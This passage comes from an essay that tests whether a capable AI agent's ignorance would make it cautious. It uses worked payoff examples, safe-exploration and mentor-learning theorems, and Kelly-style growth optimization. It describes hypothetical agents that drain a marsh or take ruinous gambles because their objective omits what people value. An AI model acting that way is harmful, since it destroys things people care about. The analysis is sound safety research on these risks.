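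Restraint is therefore the best way to learn if information arrives without the agent having to act and delay does little harm. Competition can make delay more harmful. Another commenter expects cautious AGIs to lose out to a desperate one that doesn't stop to check what is safe. If a rival might take the site while the agent waits, leaving the agent with nothing, waiting is worth 24 multiplied by the chance of keeping the site, so the agent should commit now if the chance of losing it is above one in six.

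Small trials are best if a small sample reveals most of what the agent needs and the trial can't ruin the agent. But a little information is sometimes worth nothing. Suppose preservation is worth either 0 or 30, no free news is coming, and an instrument will report which value is correct before the later chance to develop. If the report is right 73% of the time or less, the agent should ignore the instrument and develop now. The instrument is worth 1 if it is right 80% of the time, 2.5 at 90%, and 4 at 100%. A large instrument might therefore be worth building even when a small one isn't.

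The incentive to acquire is strongest when information requires scale, no easier source exists and a lot depends on the answer. The limit of 5 is in the same units as the payoffs, so if every payoff at the site were a billion times larger, the limit would be 5 billion. An agent that counts every paperclip the universe might ever contain could face a limit so high that it hardly constrains what the agent builds. But even when the stakes are high, perfect information is worth nothing to an agent, and so is a telescope, if no possible finding would change its choice.

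The limit also covers only losses that lower the agent's objective. Suppose a perfect instrument takes 3 units' worth of materials and has to stand on a drained marsh that people value at 50. The instrument is worth 4 to the agent, so the agent builds it. If the objective included the marsh, the agent would lose 53 by building the instrument, so it wouldn't build it.

### When preservation is worth nothing to the agent

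The agent has waited because preserving the site might be worth 30 to it. Suppose people still value the preserved site at 0 or 30, but the agent's objective omits this value. Preservation is then worth 0 to the agent in both cases.

| Plan | Agent's expected payoff when its objective includes preservation | When its objective omits preservation |
|---|---|---|
| Develop now | 20 | 20 |
| Wait, learn, then choose | 24 | 18 |
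| Never develop | 15 | 0 |
| Value of perfect information about the site | 5 | 0 |

The agent gains nothing by waiting and loses 2, so it develops the site at once. It still knows as little as before about what the site is worth to people, and development is still irreversible. But nothing the agent could learn about the site would make it regret developing it, and Graham-Tomasi's theorem gives a reason to wait only when such regret is possible.

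So the irreversibility effect supports the reply from ignorance only for things that affect the agent's reward, or that might. Those that might could be important, because an agent that doesn't fully understand the world can't be sure what will prove useful. Suppose it thinks the preserved site has a probability u of being worth 30 to its own objective, perhaps because a plant there makes a useful chemical, and it will find out before its later chance to develop. Waiting is then worth 30u + 18(1 − u), which is more than 20 if u is above one in six. If the agent couldn't learn, it would preserve the site only if u were above two thirds. An agent that expects to learn will therefore preserve many things that it thinks are probably useless.

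This protection is stronger when delay reduces the payoff less. If later development were worth 19.9 instead of 18, the agent would wait even if u were only 1%. The most favorable case for the reply from ignorance is a patient agent that spares almost everything because almost anything might be useful.

But the protection lasts only until the agent learns whether the site is useful. If u is 1%, there is a 99% chance that the site will prove useless and the agent will develop it after all. The protection also covers only the site's useful features, so an agent that wants the plant has no reason to spare the birds.

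### Samples and copies

An agent may not need to preserve the site to keep the option of using it. The proposal in *AGI is likely to be cautious* that an agent could store human DNA is an example of this. Suppose the agent can collect seeds and records before it develops the site, at a cost of 1, and that these would provide a fraction f of the 30 if the site proved useful. The agent then gets the income from development as well as the possible benefit of the sample. With u at one half, this is worth

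20 − 1 + 0.5 · 30f = 19 + 15f

Waiting is worth 24, so the agent prefers the sample if f is above one third, which means even a poor copy can be good enough. With a perfect copy, the agent expects 34, which is 10 more than it gets by waiting.

Better copying technology would remove more of this protection, much as a hatchery removes the fishery manager's reason to keep the mangroves. More capable agents might make better copies, so the abilities that help an agent recognize uncertainty could also make it less dependent on keeping the original.

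Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, distinguishes two meanings of "irreversible". The first is the economists' idea of lost flexibility, which option value measures. The second is ethical and concerns the loss itself rather than the lost chance to use the site later. If a marsh is destroyed, frozen seeds can preserve much of its option value, but they do little for villagers who loved the marsh as it was.

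Some things are hard to copy because the agent values them for what they will produce. For instance, a record of human society on one date wouldn't contain the discoveries people were about to make. An agent that expected those discoveries to be useful, and couldn't make them itself with fewer resources, would have a reason to keep people alive and working. It would have a reason to leave them free only if freedom made them more useful to it.

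## Can an agent that does not know the dynamics learn without ruin?

The agent at the site could wait because waiting was safe and the news arrived by itself. In many environments, though, an agent can find out what an action does only by taking it, and the action may lead into a trap. Such an agent can guarantee very little without help or prior knowledge.

### Heaven or Hell

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which.

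Regret is how much less reward a learner earns than a reference policy, here the one that goes to Heaven. Suppose Heaven pays 1 per step and Hell pays 0, and the agent picks the first action with probability p. If the first action leads to Heaven, the agent's expected regret over T steps is (1 − p)(T − 1). If the second action leads there, the expected regret is p(T − 1). The two add up to T − 1, so in at least one world the agent loses, on average, at least half of what it could have earned, however long it continues. Theorists usually want regret to be sublinear, meaning that the average loss per step tends to zero as T grows, but no learner can achieve this in both worlds.

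Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a similar example. One action keeps the agent where it is, with a reward of 1 per step, and the other takes it to a state where the reward is 0 forever. Staying put would be safe, but the agent doesn't know which action keeps it there. According to the reply from ignorance, a capable agent will hold back until it knows more. The example is a difficulty for that reply because holding back is also an action, and the agent has to know that it is safe.

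### Guarantees that assume a way back

Most guarantees in reinforcement learning avoid the problem of ruin by assuming that an agent can recover from every mistake. Some theorists assume that the agent can get from any state to any other (a "communicating" Markov decision process). Others restart the agent at regular intervals. A third approach compares the agent with the best policy starting from its current state. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent in Hell succeeds by that standard, because no other action there would earn more. Kosoy adds that algorithms with guarantees of this kind for sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

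Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, object that most physical systems would break before an agent had explored much. A robot helicopter that is learning to fly can't recover from a crash by itself. (They call a communicating MDP "ergodic". This is a weaker property than having an ergodic chain, because the agent may change its policy to get back.)

Moldovan and Abbeel require a way back instead of assuming one. People choose a safety level δ, and the agent may use a policy only if it could return to its home state with probability at least δ when recalled. Finding out whether such a policy exists is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case efficiently, so they use a stricter condition that a computer can check. The agent also needs beliefs that connect different states, so that it can learn about a danger before reaching it.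 *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) similarly has a rover explore an unknown map by taking only actions it already knows to be safe.

A requirement to return could protect an omitted variable, but people have to add that requirement, and it covers only what they put in the state description. If the pumping agent's home state includes a wet marsh, the rule forbids digging the ditch because the agent could not then return, but if the state description covers only the well, the rule allows the ditch.

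### Optimism near a trap

Exploration usually relies on optimism, which means treating anything unfamiliar as if it were as good as it could plausibly be. The R-MAX algorithm, for example, adds a bonus equal to the highest possible reward to every transition the agent doesn't know well. This works in a communicating MDP because either the unfamiliar action is as good as the agent assumed, or the agent learns that it isn't and can go back.

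The second half of this argument fails near a trap. Suppose a familiar action gives a reward of 1 per step and an untried one might give up to 3. The optimistic agent takes the untried action even if that action is almost certain to end in ruin, because the agent considers only the best plausible case.

Optimism can fail even without a trap if the model contains states that the agent can't reach. In the video game Breakout, for instance, a wall with a hole in the middle is a valid picture, but the player can't produce it from a full wall. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, explain that optimistic algorithms keep trying to reach such states, so their regret grows linearly.

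Fruit and colleagues' algorithm stops considering a transition to an unseen state once the agent has tried an action often enough without seeing it. With 100 combinations of state and action, the agent must have tried the action about 100 times at the millionth step. This reduces regret to roughly the square root of T. However, Fruit and colleagues assume the agent can return to its starting state from any state it can reach, so their guarantee doesn't cover traps.

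### Agents that must try everything

An agent could aim for less than sublinear regret by accepting its past mistakes and trying only to eventually act as well as possible from where it is. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if it achieves this with probability 1 in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that even this aim is ruinous.

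The theorem's one assumption about the true environment, called No Heaven, is that the agent's prospects never approach receiving the highest possible reward forever. Under this assumption, any event, with probability 1, either happens or becomes inaccessible. "Inaccessible" means that, after some point, the agent no longer has recurring, recognizable opportunities to cause the event with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or so limited that it could not destroy itself if it tried.

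The proof has two steps.

1. Suppose the agent keeps getting the chance to carry out some plan but does so only a finite number of times, say nine. We can describe another environment that is identical so far but pays the highest reward forever after the tenth time. The agent can't tell these environments apart, so in the second it would also stop at nine and miss Heaven. It would then not be asymptotically optimal. The agent must therefore carry out every such plan infinitely often.
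2. If a plan has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent survives 100 attempts with a probability of at most 37% and 1,000 attempts with at most 0.004%. Over infinitely many attempts, survival has probability zero.

One of the three recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested this and so could not be sure he wasn't missing something wonderful, but an asymptotically optimal agent has to test it.

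The theorem covers any event that the agent's observations would reveal, including the loss of an omitted variable. If the pumping agent is asymptotically optimal, has a camera on the marsh, and keeps having the chance to drain it, it will do so unless it first loses the ability. It will drain the marsh because doing so might bring Heaven, even if it has no use for the water. The agent's ignorance can therefore drive variables to extreme values without any competition for resources.

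The result is weaker as a prediction about real systems. It doesn't specify when the damage happens, and it concerns agents with a guarantee that holds in every computable environment, which engineers have little reason to demand. Cohen and colleagues conclude that researchers should look for a different goal.

### A Bayesian gamble

A Bayes-optimal agent assigns a probability to each possible environment and maximizes expected reward. The best-known theoretical example is AIXI, which considers every computable environment. AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal, because it may stop exploring when it expects to lose more reward by exploring than it would gain.

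Cohen and colleagues show this with a smaller agent whose discount factor is 0.9. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that it always gives 0. The agent initially assigns a 25% probability to the second action already giving 1. On a scale where a steady reward of 1 is worth 1, trying that action once is worth about 0.59 and never trying it is worth 0.5, so the agent explores. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will never give a reward rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops exploring.

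That agent risks only a little reward on each try. Now suppose a known action gives a reward of 1 per step, and an untried one gives 3 per step forever with probability q and otherwise 0 forever. The untried action is worth 3q/(1 − γ) and the known one 1/(1 − γ), so the agent tries the untried action whenever q exceeds one third, accepting up to a two-thirds chance of permanent loss. The discount factor γ cancels out, so the agent's patience doesn't affect this choice.

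Irreversibility still makes the agent more careful. If it could return to the known action after one bad step, it would gamble at much worse odds. The table shows the value of q above which it gambles, for different prize sizes.

| Reward per step if the untried action is good | Threshold if a bad result is permanent | Threshold if the agent can go back after one step, with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
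| 1.5 | 67% | 17% |
| 3 | 33% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.1% |

With a prize of 100, the agent accepts almost a 99% chance of losing everything. An optimist would gamble at any q above zero, and an agent planning for the worst case would never gamble. All three know equally little about the untried action, so ignorance of the dynamics can lead to caution or boldness, depending on the agent's prior, the payoffs and its decision rule. These thresholds would be the same if the untried action also dried out the marsh.

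### Caution that comes from the prior

Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the prior can completely determine what a Bayesian agent is careful about. For any computable policy, they construct a "dogmatic" prior that gives a large weight to a world that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates.

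While the agent follows the policy, the punishing world produces the same observations as the ordinary one, so the agent never gets evidence against it. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent gives the punishing world a probability of about 99%. Deviating is then worth at most about 0.01, even if the ordinary world would give the maximum reward. The agent keeps following the policy as long as it expects more than that from doing so.

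If the policy is to pump gently, the agent looks conservative. But the policy could also be to drain every marsh in the region, and the agent would then consider stopping too dangerous. Leike and Hutter built this prior to show what can go wrong, so it isn't evidence of what trained systems believe. But it shows that an agent can be extremely reluctant to try anything unfamiliar and still do extreme things if it is used to them.

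More exploration would correct the agent's dogmatic beliefs. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests Thompson sampling, in which the agent repeatedly picks a possible world at random, with probabilities set by its beliefs, and acts as if that world were real. But this brings back the risk of ruin, because Thompson sampling is one of the methods that Cohen and colleagues prove will lead to destruction or incapacity.

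### A safe way to do nothing

An agent has a better chance of learning without ruin if it knows at least one safe action. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that sees a new situation at each step and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to a policy it learned earlier. Committing gives a reward of at most 1, but the possible loss is unlimited. That policy works well in familiar situations, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from them.

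They prove that some caution is necessary, because an agent that always commits on the first step can have infinite expected regret if very unfamiliar situations are common enough. They also prove that caution cannot always prevent linear regret. Suppose every situation is at distance T from the familiar one, where T is the number of steps. Committing always gives a reward of 1 in one possible world and 1 − LT in another. Committing even once loses about LT in the second world, and never committing loses T in the first, so regret is linear in T either way.

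Between these extremes, their algorithm achieves sublinear regret when situations are independent draws from a fixed distribution. It abstains whenever a situation is too far from the familiar one. In closer situations, it commits until the evidence shows that committing does harm. The distance beyond which it abstains grows slowly with the number of steps and is about 14 for a million steps.

Abstaining is "safe" here only in the sense that it gives a reward of 0. It might also protect variables the reward omits, since an agent that does nothing won't dig ditches that drain the marsh. But if the agent controls a pump that keeps running unless someone turns it down, doing nothing could drain the marsh. In familiar situations, the agent stops only when its own reward falls.

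### Learning with an advisor

An agent in Heaven or Hell could also ask someone who knows where each action leads. Cohen and colleagues compare this to how parents try to make a child's surroundings nearly safe to explore: "Breaking an arm is fine; breaking a neck is not." Their own agent, Mentee, explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. They prove that the probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero and that Mentee eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. They don't prove that Mentee is safe, since it might still generalize badly and enter a trap while acting on its own.

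In one experiment, Mentee moved around a 10 × 10 grid with hidden traps. An agent that entered a trap received a penalty of 30 on every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

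Kosoy proves a stronger result, a regret bound, but for a narrower class of environments. The proof assumes finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses, where each hypothesis describes both how the world works and how the advisor behaves. The agent regularly picks a hypothesis at random according to its beliefs and follows the best policy for it. It takes an action itself only if the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis the agent hasn't discarded. Otherwise, it lets the advisor choose.

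If the planning horizon 1/(1 − γ) is 10,000 steps, the bound on regret is 1,000 times a constant and the bound on delegations is 10 times a constant, where both constants grow with the number of hypotheses. The advisor must be "sane", which means it never takes an action that lowers the best achievable long-run reward, and it takes the optimal action with at least some small probability.

Both conditions refer only to the agent's reward. In the village, a sane advisor would never pump hard before the ditch exists, because that would put the well at risk. But digging the ditch is the best action for long-run water, so a sane advisor must sometimes dig it. A villager who would never drain the marsh doesn't qualify as a sane advisor, so the guarantee wouldn't apply.

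### When the states never repeat

A finite set of states is a strong assumption, because real situations rarely repeat exactly. Without it, even a perfect mentor may not be enough to prevent catastrophe. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), Plaut, Zhu and Russell study an agent that must avoid catastrophe at every step and can ask for help from a mentor who always avoids it. They prove that if the share of steps on which the agent asks shrinks to zero, its worst-case probability of catastrophe approaches 1.

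The proof divides the possible situations into many sections and chooses the right action in each independently, so asking in one section reveals nothing about the others. With a million steps, 1,000 questions and about 32,000 sections, for example, the agent has to guess in nearly all the sections. Each wrong guess carries a less than 1 in 60,000 risk of catastrophe, but after about half a million wrong guesses, the agent has about a 2% chance of having avoided it.

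The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn from examples. Plaut and colleagues build on this to get high reward as well as safety, in environments with traps, infinitely many states and no resets. They also need an assumption called local generalization. If π is the mentor's policy and P(s, a) is the distribution over next states after action a in state s, then

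‖P(s, π(s)) − P(s, π(s′))‖ ≤ L‖s − s′‖

So if the agent is in state s and copies what the mentor would do in a similar state s′, the probabilities of what happens next change by at most L times the distance between the states. For example, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray are usually treated the same way. If the risk of cancer jumped at exactly 3 mm, a description based on size alone would violate the assumption.

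The proof consists of three reductions, each of which turns a solution to an easier learning problem into a solution to a harder one.

1. It starts with a learner that predicts the mentor's action at every step, then sees the right answer and makes few mistakes. The agent instead sees the answer on a random k of its T steps, on average. This multiplies the bound on mistakes by at most T/k.
2. Before acting on a prediction, the agent checks whether it has seen the mentor take that action in a state within a distance ε. If not, it asks and copies the mentor. A wrong prediction that passes this check adds at most Lε to the risk of catastrophe.
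3. An agent that avoids catastrophe in this way, whatever counts as a catastrophe, also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. It can fall behind only by reaching worse states or by acting worse in the states it reaches, and the second reduction limits both.

Suppose one number describes each state, T is a million and L is 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent gets about 32,000 random answers and makes about 32 mistakes. If ε is 0.001, each mistake adds at most 0.1% to the risk of catastrophe, so together they add at most about 3%. The agent's regret is then at most about 3% of T.

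When each state is described by n numbers, the bounds on regret and on the number of questions both grow as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). The agent has to ask in every region of an n-dimensional space, and the number of regions grows exponentially with n.

| Numbers describing a state (n) | Bound on the share of steps with a question, for T = 1 million | Steps needed to bring this bound down to 1% |
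|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 93% | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

Even a small camera image contains thousands of numbers, so for most real agents the theorem shows only that learning without ruin is possible in principle. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a state is, which nobody has. A set of examples collected beforehand could considerably reduce the number of questions it asks. Whether trained systems ask for help when they should is a separate question that has to be tested empirically.

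### What the mentor's behavior carries over

Plaut and colleagues' agent never observes rewards and learns only from the mentor's actions, so its behavior doesn't depend on the reward function, and the regret bound holds for every reward function. We can therefore apply the bound to a reward function nobody wrote down, such as one that gives 1 for every day the marsh is wet. If the mentor would keep the marsh wet, the agent will do nearly as well. In the example with one number per state, it would lose at most about 3% of the mentor's wet days on average, which could mean a 3% chance that the marsh dries out at the start.

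Imitating a mentor protects an omitted variable, even if the agent doesn't know that anyone loves the marsh. But the state description has to include the marsh, or the agent can't tell when its condition is unfamiliar. The agent also does no better than its mentor, so if the mentor would dig the ditch, the agent probably will too.

Mentee has a different guarantee because it maximizes a given reward when it isn't deferring to its mentor. It is guaranteed to earn at least the mentor's reward, and it can earn more. Suppose its mentor pumps gently every day and never digs. Once Mentee is confident enough that a ditch would make hard pumping safe, it will dig the ditch, pump hard, and get more water than the mentor. An agent that can outperform its mentor in this way may also depart from how the mentor treats everything the reward leaves out.

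Cohen and colleagues note that a mentor may also avoid some very dangerous sequences of actions without recognizing the danger, only because the sequences are complex and unfamiliar. An agent that copies the mentor closely will avoid them too. But if the mentor switches to a new pump without knowing that it lowers the water under the marsh, the agent will switch too.

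## Does caring about one long run, rather than the expected value, make an agent moderate?

Most of the agents discussed so far maximize expected reward, which averages over all possible outcomes, though an agent experiences only one of them. Some researchers in economics and machine learning argue that an agent should instead maximize what it gets over time in a single run. When gains and losses compound, this can lead an agent that would otherwise stake everything to stake only a modest share.

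### A bet that almost everyone loses

Suppose an agent stakes a fraction F of its wealth on each toss of a fair coin. It gains 50% of the stake on heads and loses 40% on tails, so each toss multiplies its wealth by 1 + 0.5F or 1 − 0.4F. Expected wealth grows by a factor of 1 + 0.05F per toss. This is highest when F is 1, so an agent that maximizes expected wealth stakes everything on every toss.

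After two such tosses, its wealth is 225, 90, 90 or 36, with equal probability. The average is 110.25, but three of the four outcomes are losses. Over a long run, heads and tails come up about equally often, and one of each multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9, a loss of about 5.1% per round. The agent needs at least 558 heads to be ahead after 1,000 rounds, which happens in about one run in 7,000. Expected wealth keeps growing only because the luckiest runs end with enormous sums.

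Patience makes the delivery robot avoid the crowd, but it doesn't make an expected-wealth maximizer bet less. Staking everything maximizes expected final wealth whether the game lasts one round or a million.

### The stake that grows fastest

Because wealth multiplies from round to round, its logarithm adds up. By the law of large numbers, the average change in log wealth per round approaches its expected value along almost every run:

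g(F) = ½ ln(1 + 0.5F) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4F) = ½ ln(1 + 0.1F − 0.2F²)

The expression in the last bracket is highest where its slope, 0.1 − 0.4F, is zero, so the growth-optimal stake is one quarter. At that stake, wealth grows by √1.0125 − 1, or about 0.6%, per round. This method is called the Kelly criterion, after John Kelly, who published it in 1956.

| Stake | Growth of expected wealth per round | Long-run growth per round along almost every run | Median wealth after 1,000 rounds |
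|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 100 |
| 25% | 1.25% | 0.6% | 49,800 |
| 50% | 2.5% | 0% | 100 |
| 75% | 3.75% | −1.9% | 0.0000005 |
| 100% | 5% | −5.1% | about 10⁻²¹ |

*Distinguishing Risk Preferences using Repeated Gambles* (2023) explains that the agent with the highest growth rate is guaranteed to end up richer than all others as the number of rounds tends to infinity. But this can take many rounds. An agent that stakes a quarter of its wealth is ahead of one that stakes half in about 69% of cases after 100 rounds, and in about 96% after 1,000.

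Growth maximization is moderate here partly because the odds are only slightly favorable. If tails cost 25% of the stake instead of 40%, the growth-optimal stake would be the agent's entire wealth. If tails cost only 10%, the agent would do best to borrow enough to stake four times its wealth.

Moderation also depends on how the gamble repeats. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, compare two ways of repeating the same coin toss, starting with $1. In one, each round multiplies wealth by 1.5 or 0.6. In the other, the agent wins $0.50 or loses $0.40 each round, however much it has. With these fixed amounts, wealth grows by about 5 cents per round along almost every long run, as does its expected value. Maximizing long-run growth is then the same as maximizing expected gain, so a larger bet on the same terms is always better.

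Peters and Gell-Mann consider multiplication a more realistic model of wealth than addition. But many artificial agents have objectives that accumulate by addition, such as the total amount of water a pump delivers. As long as the well can't cave in, caring about one long run gives the agent running the pump no reason to pump less.

### What trained agents learn to stake

A trained agent only approximates the expected value from a limited number of runs, so it might avoid the extreme policy by accident. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues tested this in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (2023) using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They trained PPO for 100,000 episodes to choose the stake in the coin toss, then ran each learned policy 100 times for 1,000 rounds, starting each run with 100.

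| Reward during training | Median final wealth | Mean final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Change in wealth | 0.00025 | 115 |
| Change in the logarithm of wealth | 5,645 | 15,883 |
| Change in a learned transformation of wealth | 17,517 | 956,884 |

With the raw reward, the agent did better than it would have by staking everything, but still lost nearly all its wealth in a typical run. When the researchers ran this policy a million times, its mean wealth rose to about 48,000 because the larger sample included more of the rare lucky runs. The agent had learned to value risky stakes from similar runs during training.

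The logarithm is the right transformation only if wealth compounds, and a learning agent may not know whether it does. The method in the last row therefore learns a transformation from data. It estimates how the typical size of a change in wealth depends on the current level, then rescales wealth so that changes are about equally large everywhere. If v(u) is the variance of the next change when wealth is u, the transformation is

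h(x) = ∫ du / √v(u), taken up to x

In the coin toss, changes are proportional to wealth, so √v(u) is proportional to u and the integral gives a logarithm. The results vary between training runs. Both transformed agents were probably still some way from the best policy, since a constant stake of one quarter gives a median of about 49,800.

Penalizing risk in the wrong way leads to the opposite extreme, where an agent avoids losses by staking nothing but gives up all growth. PPO consistently learned to do this when trained with a risk-averse exponential transformation, which is popular in research on risk-sensitive learning. Agents trained on logarithms also sometimes got stuck staking nothing.

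Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, add a second term to the usual objective instead of transforming wealth:

(1 − λ) × expected discounted reward + λ × long-run growth rate

Here λ lies between 0 and 1. If rewards compound, the geometric mean of the growth factors gives the long-run growth rate. For unknown rewards, Sheng and Baumann roughly estimate this mean by adding up the reward over the last N steps and taking the Nth root, keeping the sign. When N is 2, a total of 100 counts as 10 and −100 counts as −10. This shrinks large losses as well as large gains, so it isn't simply a penalty for risk.

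A third remedy, by Verbruggen, Vanhoyweghen and Ginis, keeps the reward unchanged but makes the agent face the same choice many times within each training episode. In the experiment that Baumann and colleagues describe in their 2026 review, the agent chooses between a safe option and a risky one. If the safe option leaves wealth unchanged and the risky one multiplies it by 0.6 with probability p and by 1.5 otherwise, an agent that maximizes expected wealth takes the risk when p is below about 56%. An agent that maximizes growth takes it only when p is below about 44%. Agents trained on single rounds switch to the safe option near 56%, and agents trained on repeated rounds switch near 44%.

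This third remedy seems to rely on the learner's limited experience. Repeating the gamble wouldn't change the switching point for an exact optimizer of expected final wealth, because the expected growth factors multiply. But in long episodes, the lucky runs that keep the expected value high become so rare that a learner hardly ever sees them, and its estimate of expected wealth falls towards the typical result. A learner with a good model of the game could calculate the value of those runs and might go back to the riskier policy.

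All three remedies produced winning policies in the coin toss, but there is less evidence from other tasks. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues trained agents to balance a pole on a cart and to move a two-link robot arm to a target, then made the pole or a link longer and tested them again. They compared a simple learning algorithm, REINFORCE, with and without the learned transformation over five runs. On the cart, the agent with the transformation came slightly closer to the maximum score of 200. On the arm, only the agent with the transformation coped with the longer link.

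Sheng and Baumann tested the growth-rate term on the same pole-balancing task and on a simulated moon landing. It raised the median score for every nonzero λ they tried in the landing task, and for most values in pole balancing. But they describe the rewards in pole balancing as "relatively ergodic", so some of the benefit may not come from the gap between the two averages. Their theory assumes the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out traps. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge in their review that nobody has yet applied any of the three methods beyond relatively simple environments, or developed a principled measure of how non-ergodic a task is.

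### Why average reward does not solve the problem

Average-reward learning drops discounting and maximizes reward per step over an endless future. It averages over possible runs before letting time go to infinity, and in the coin toss, reversing that order changes the result.

Suppose the reward is the change in wealth and the game lasts 100 rounds. An agent that stakes everything has an expected gain of about 130 per round, compared with 2.5 for one that stakes a quarter of its wealth. But in the median run, the agent that stakes everything loses about 1 per round, while the other gains about 0.9. As the game gets longer, the expected gain per round from staking everything grows without limit, although almost every run ends in ruin. Baumann and colleagues point out that average-reward learning therefore still favors staking everything.

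Averaging along a single run wouldn't be enough to fix this either. An agent that loses its initial 100 over an endless game averages zero loss per round, the same as an agent that never bets. At any stake between zero and one half, the average gain is infinite, so the criterion can't identify one quarter as the best stake. The reward has to be the change in log wealth. With that reward, the average along one run matches the expected value, and average-reward learning would also favor the growth-optimal stake.

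### Is expected utility at fault?

Peters and Gell-Mann draw a much broader conclusion from examples like this. They propose defining rationality as maximizing the growth of wealth over time, and argue that this definition makes utility functions unnecessary. In their view, an expected value matters to an individual only if it also describes what happens to that individual over time. This approach is called ergodicity economics.

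Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, object that expected utility theory doesn't assume this. Under the theory, an agent assigns a utility to each final outcome, weights it by its probability, and chooses the option with the highest total. The theory can apply to a decision one person makes once, without averaging over time or parallel worlds. On this view, the coin toss is a problem for agents whose utility is proportional to wealth, but not for expected utility theory in general.

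In the coin toss, maximizing expected utility can lead to a cautious or a reckless stake, depending on the agent's utility function. Relative risk aversion measures how strongly an agent dislikes gambles proportional to its wealth. If it is constant, it determines the stake that maximizes expected utility. An agent with a risk aversion of 2 stakes about 12% of its wealth. With 1, which corresponds to logarithmic utility, it stakes 25%. With 0.5 it stakes 50%, and with 0 it stakes everything.

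Doctor and colleagues also argue that the growth rate is a poor guide over a few rounds. Suppose someone with $10,000 must choose between two processes, each lasting three rounds. The first always divides wealth by 1,000 each round, leaving a thousandth of a cent at the end. The second multiplies wealth by 10 with probability 0.9999 each round, but otherwise divides it by 10 to the power 200,000. The first has the higher growth rate because the second's possible loss is so extreme. But the second has a more than 99.9% chance of ending with $10 million, and almost everyone would choose it.

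Over tens of thousands of rounds, the disaster would probably happen and the first process would come out ahead. So the example shows that growth rates can mislead over short periods, not that they fail in the long run. It also counts against logarithmic utility, because an agent maximizing it would choose the first process too. Defenders of expected utility can avoid this result by picking a different utility function.

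Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, compares growth maximization with expected utility theory using an investor who divides wealth between a safe asset and a risky one. If the risky asset's expected return exceeds the safe rate by m and its volatility is σ, growth maximization puts a share m/σ² of wealth into it, while expected utility with constant relative risk aversion ρ puts in m/(ρσ²). The two shares are equal only when ρ is 1. With m at 5% and σ at 20%, the growth maximizer borrows to invest 125% of its wealth, while an investor with a ρ of 4 invests about 31%. Growth maximization is moderate compared with maximizing expected wealth, but many ordinary investors would consider it bold.

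The agreement with logarithmic utility also requires wealth to compound. Peters and Adamou (2018), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, extend the idea to other processes, each of which determines how wealth is transformed. The transformation is logarithmic when wealth compounds and linear when wealth changes by fixed amounts. For example, suppose an agent with 100 can repeatedly bet to win a fixed 50 or lose a fixed 40 on a coin toss. An agent that maximizes growth would bet at any level of wealth, because the average gain is 5. An agent that judged each toss by logarithmic utility would refuse until it had more than 200. The growth maximizer is the bolder of the two, and starting from 100 it has a one-in-eight chance of going into debt within three tosses.

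The independence axiom of expected utility theory requires that an agent's preference between two gambles stay the same if both are mixed with the same third gamble. *On The Independence Axiom*, a LessWrong post, argues that growth maximizers can violate this axiom because their preferences depend on the overall process, which mixing in another gamble may change. It adds that nobody could exploit them through a series of trades as long as they choose a plan for the whole run and stick to it.

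In 2023, Matthew Ford and John Kay argued that growth-optimal approaches are always incompatible with expected utility theory, and that a general theory of decisions under uncertainty must include psychology. In *Reply to “The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty”*, Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023) interpret them as claiming that ergodicity economics applies only where no measurable uncertainty is left. They respond that uncertainty is large in the situations their model covers. The coin toss suggests how the uncertainty can seem either small or large. After 1,000 rounds of staking a quarter of wealth, the growth rate is usually within about 0.35 percentage points of its long-run value, but a difference of that size changes final wealth by a factor of 34 in either direction.

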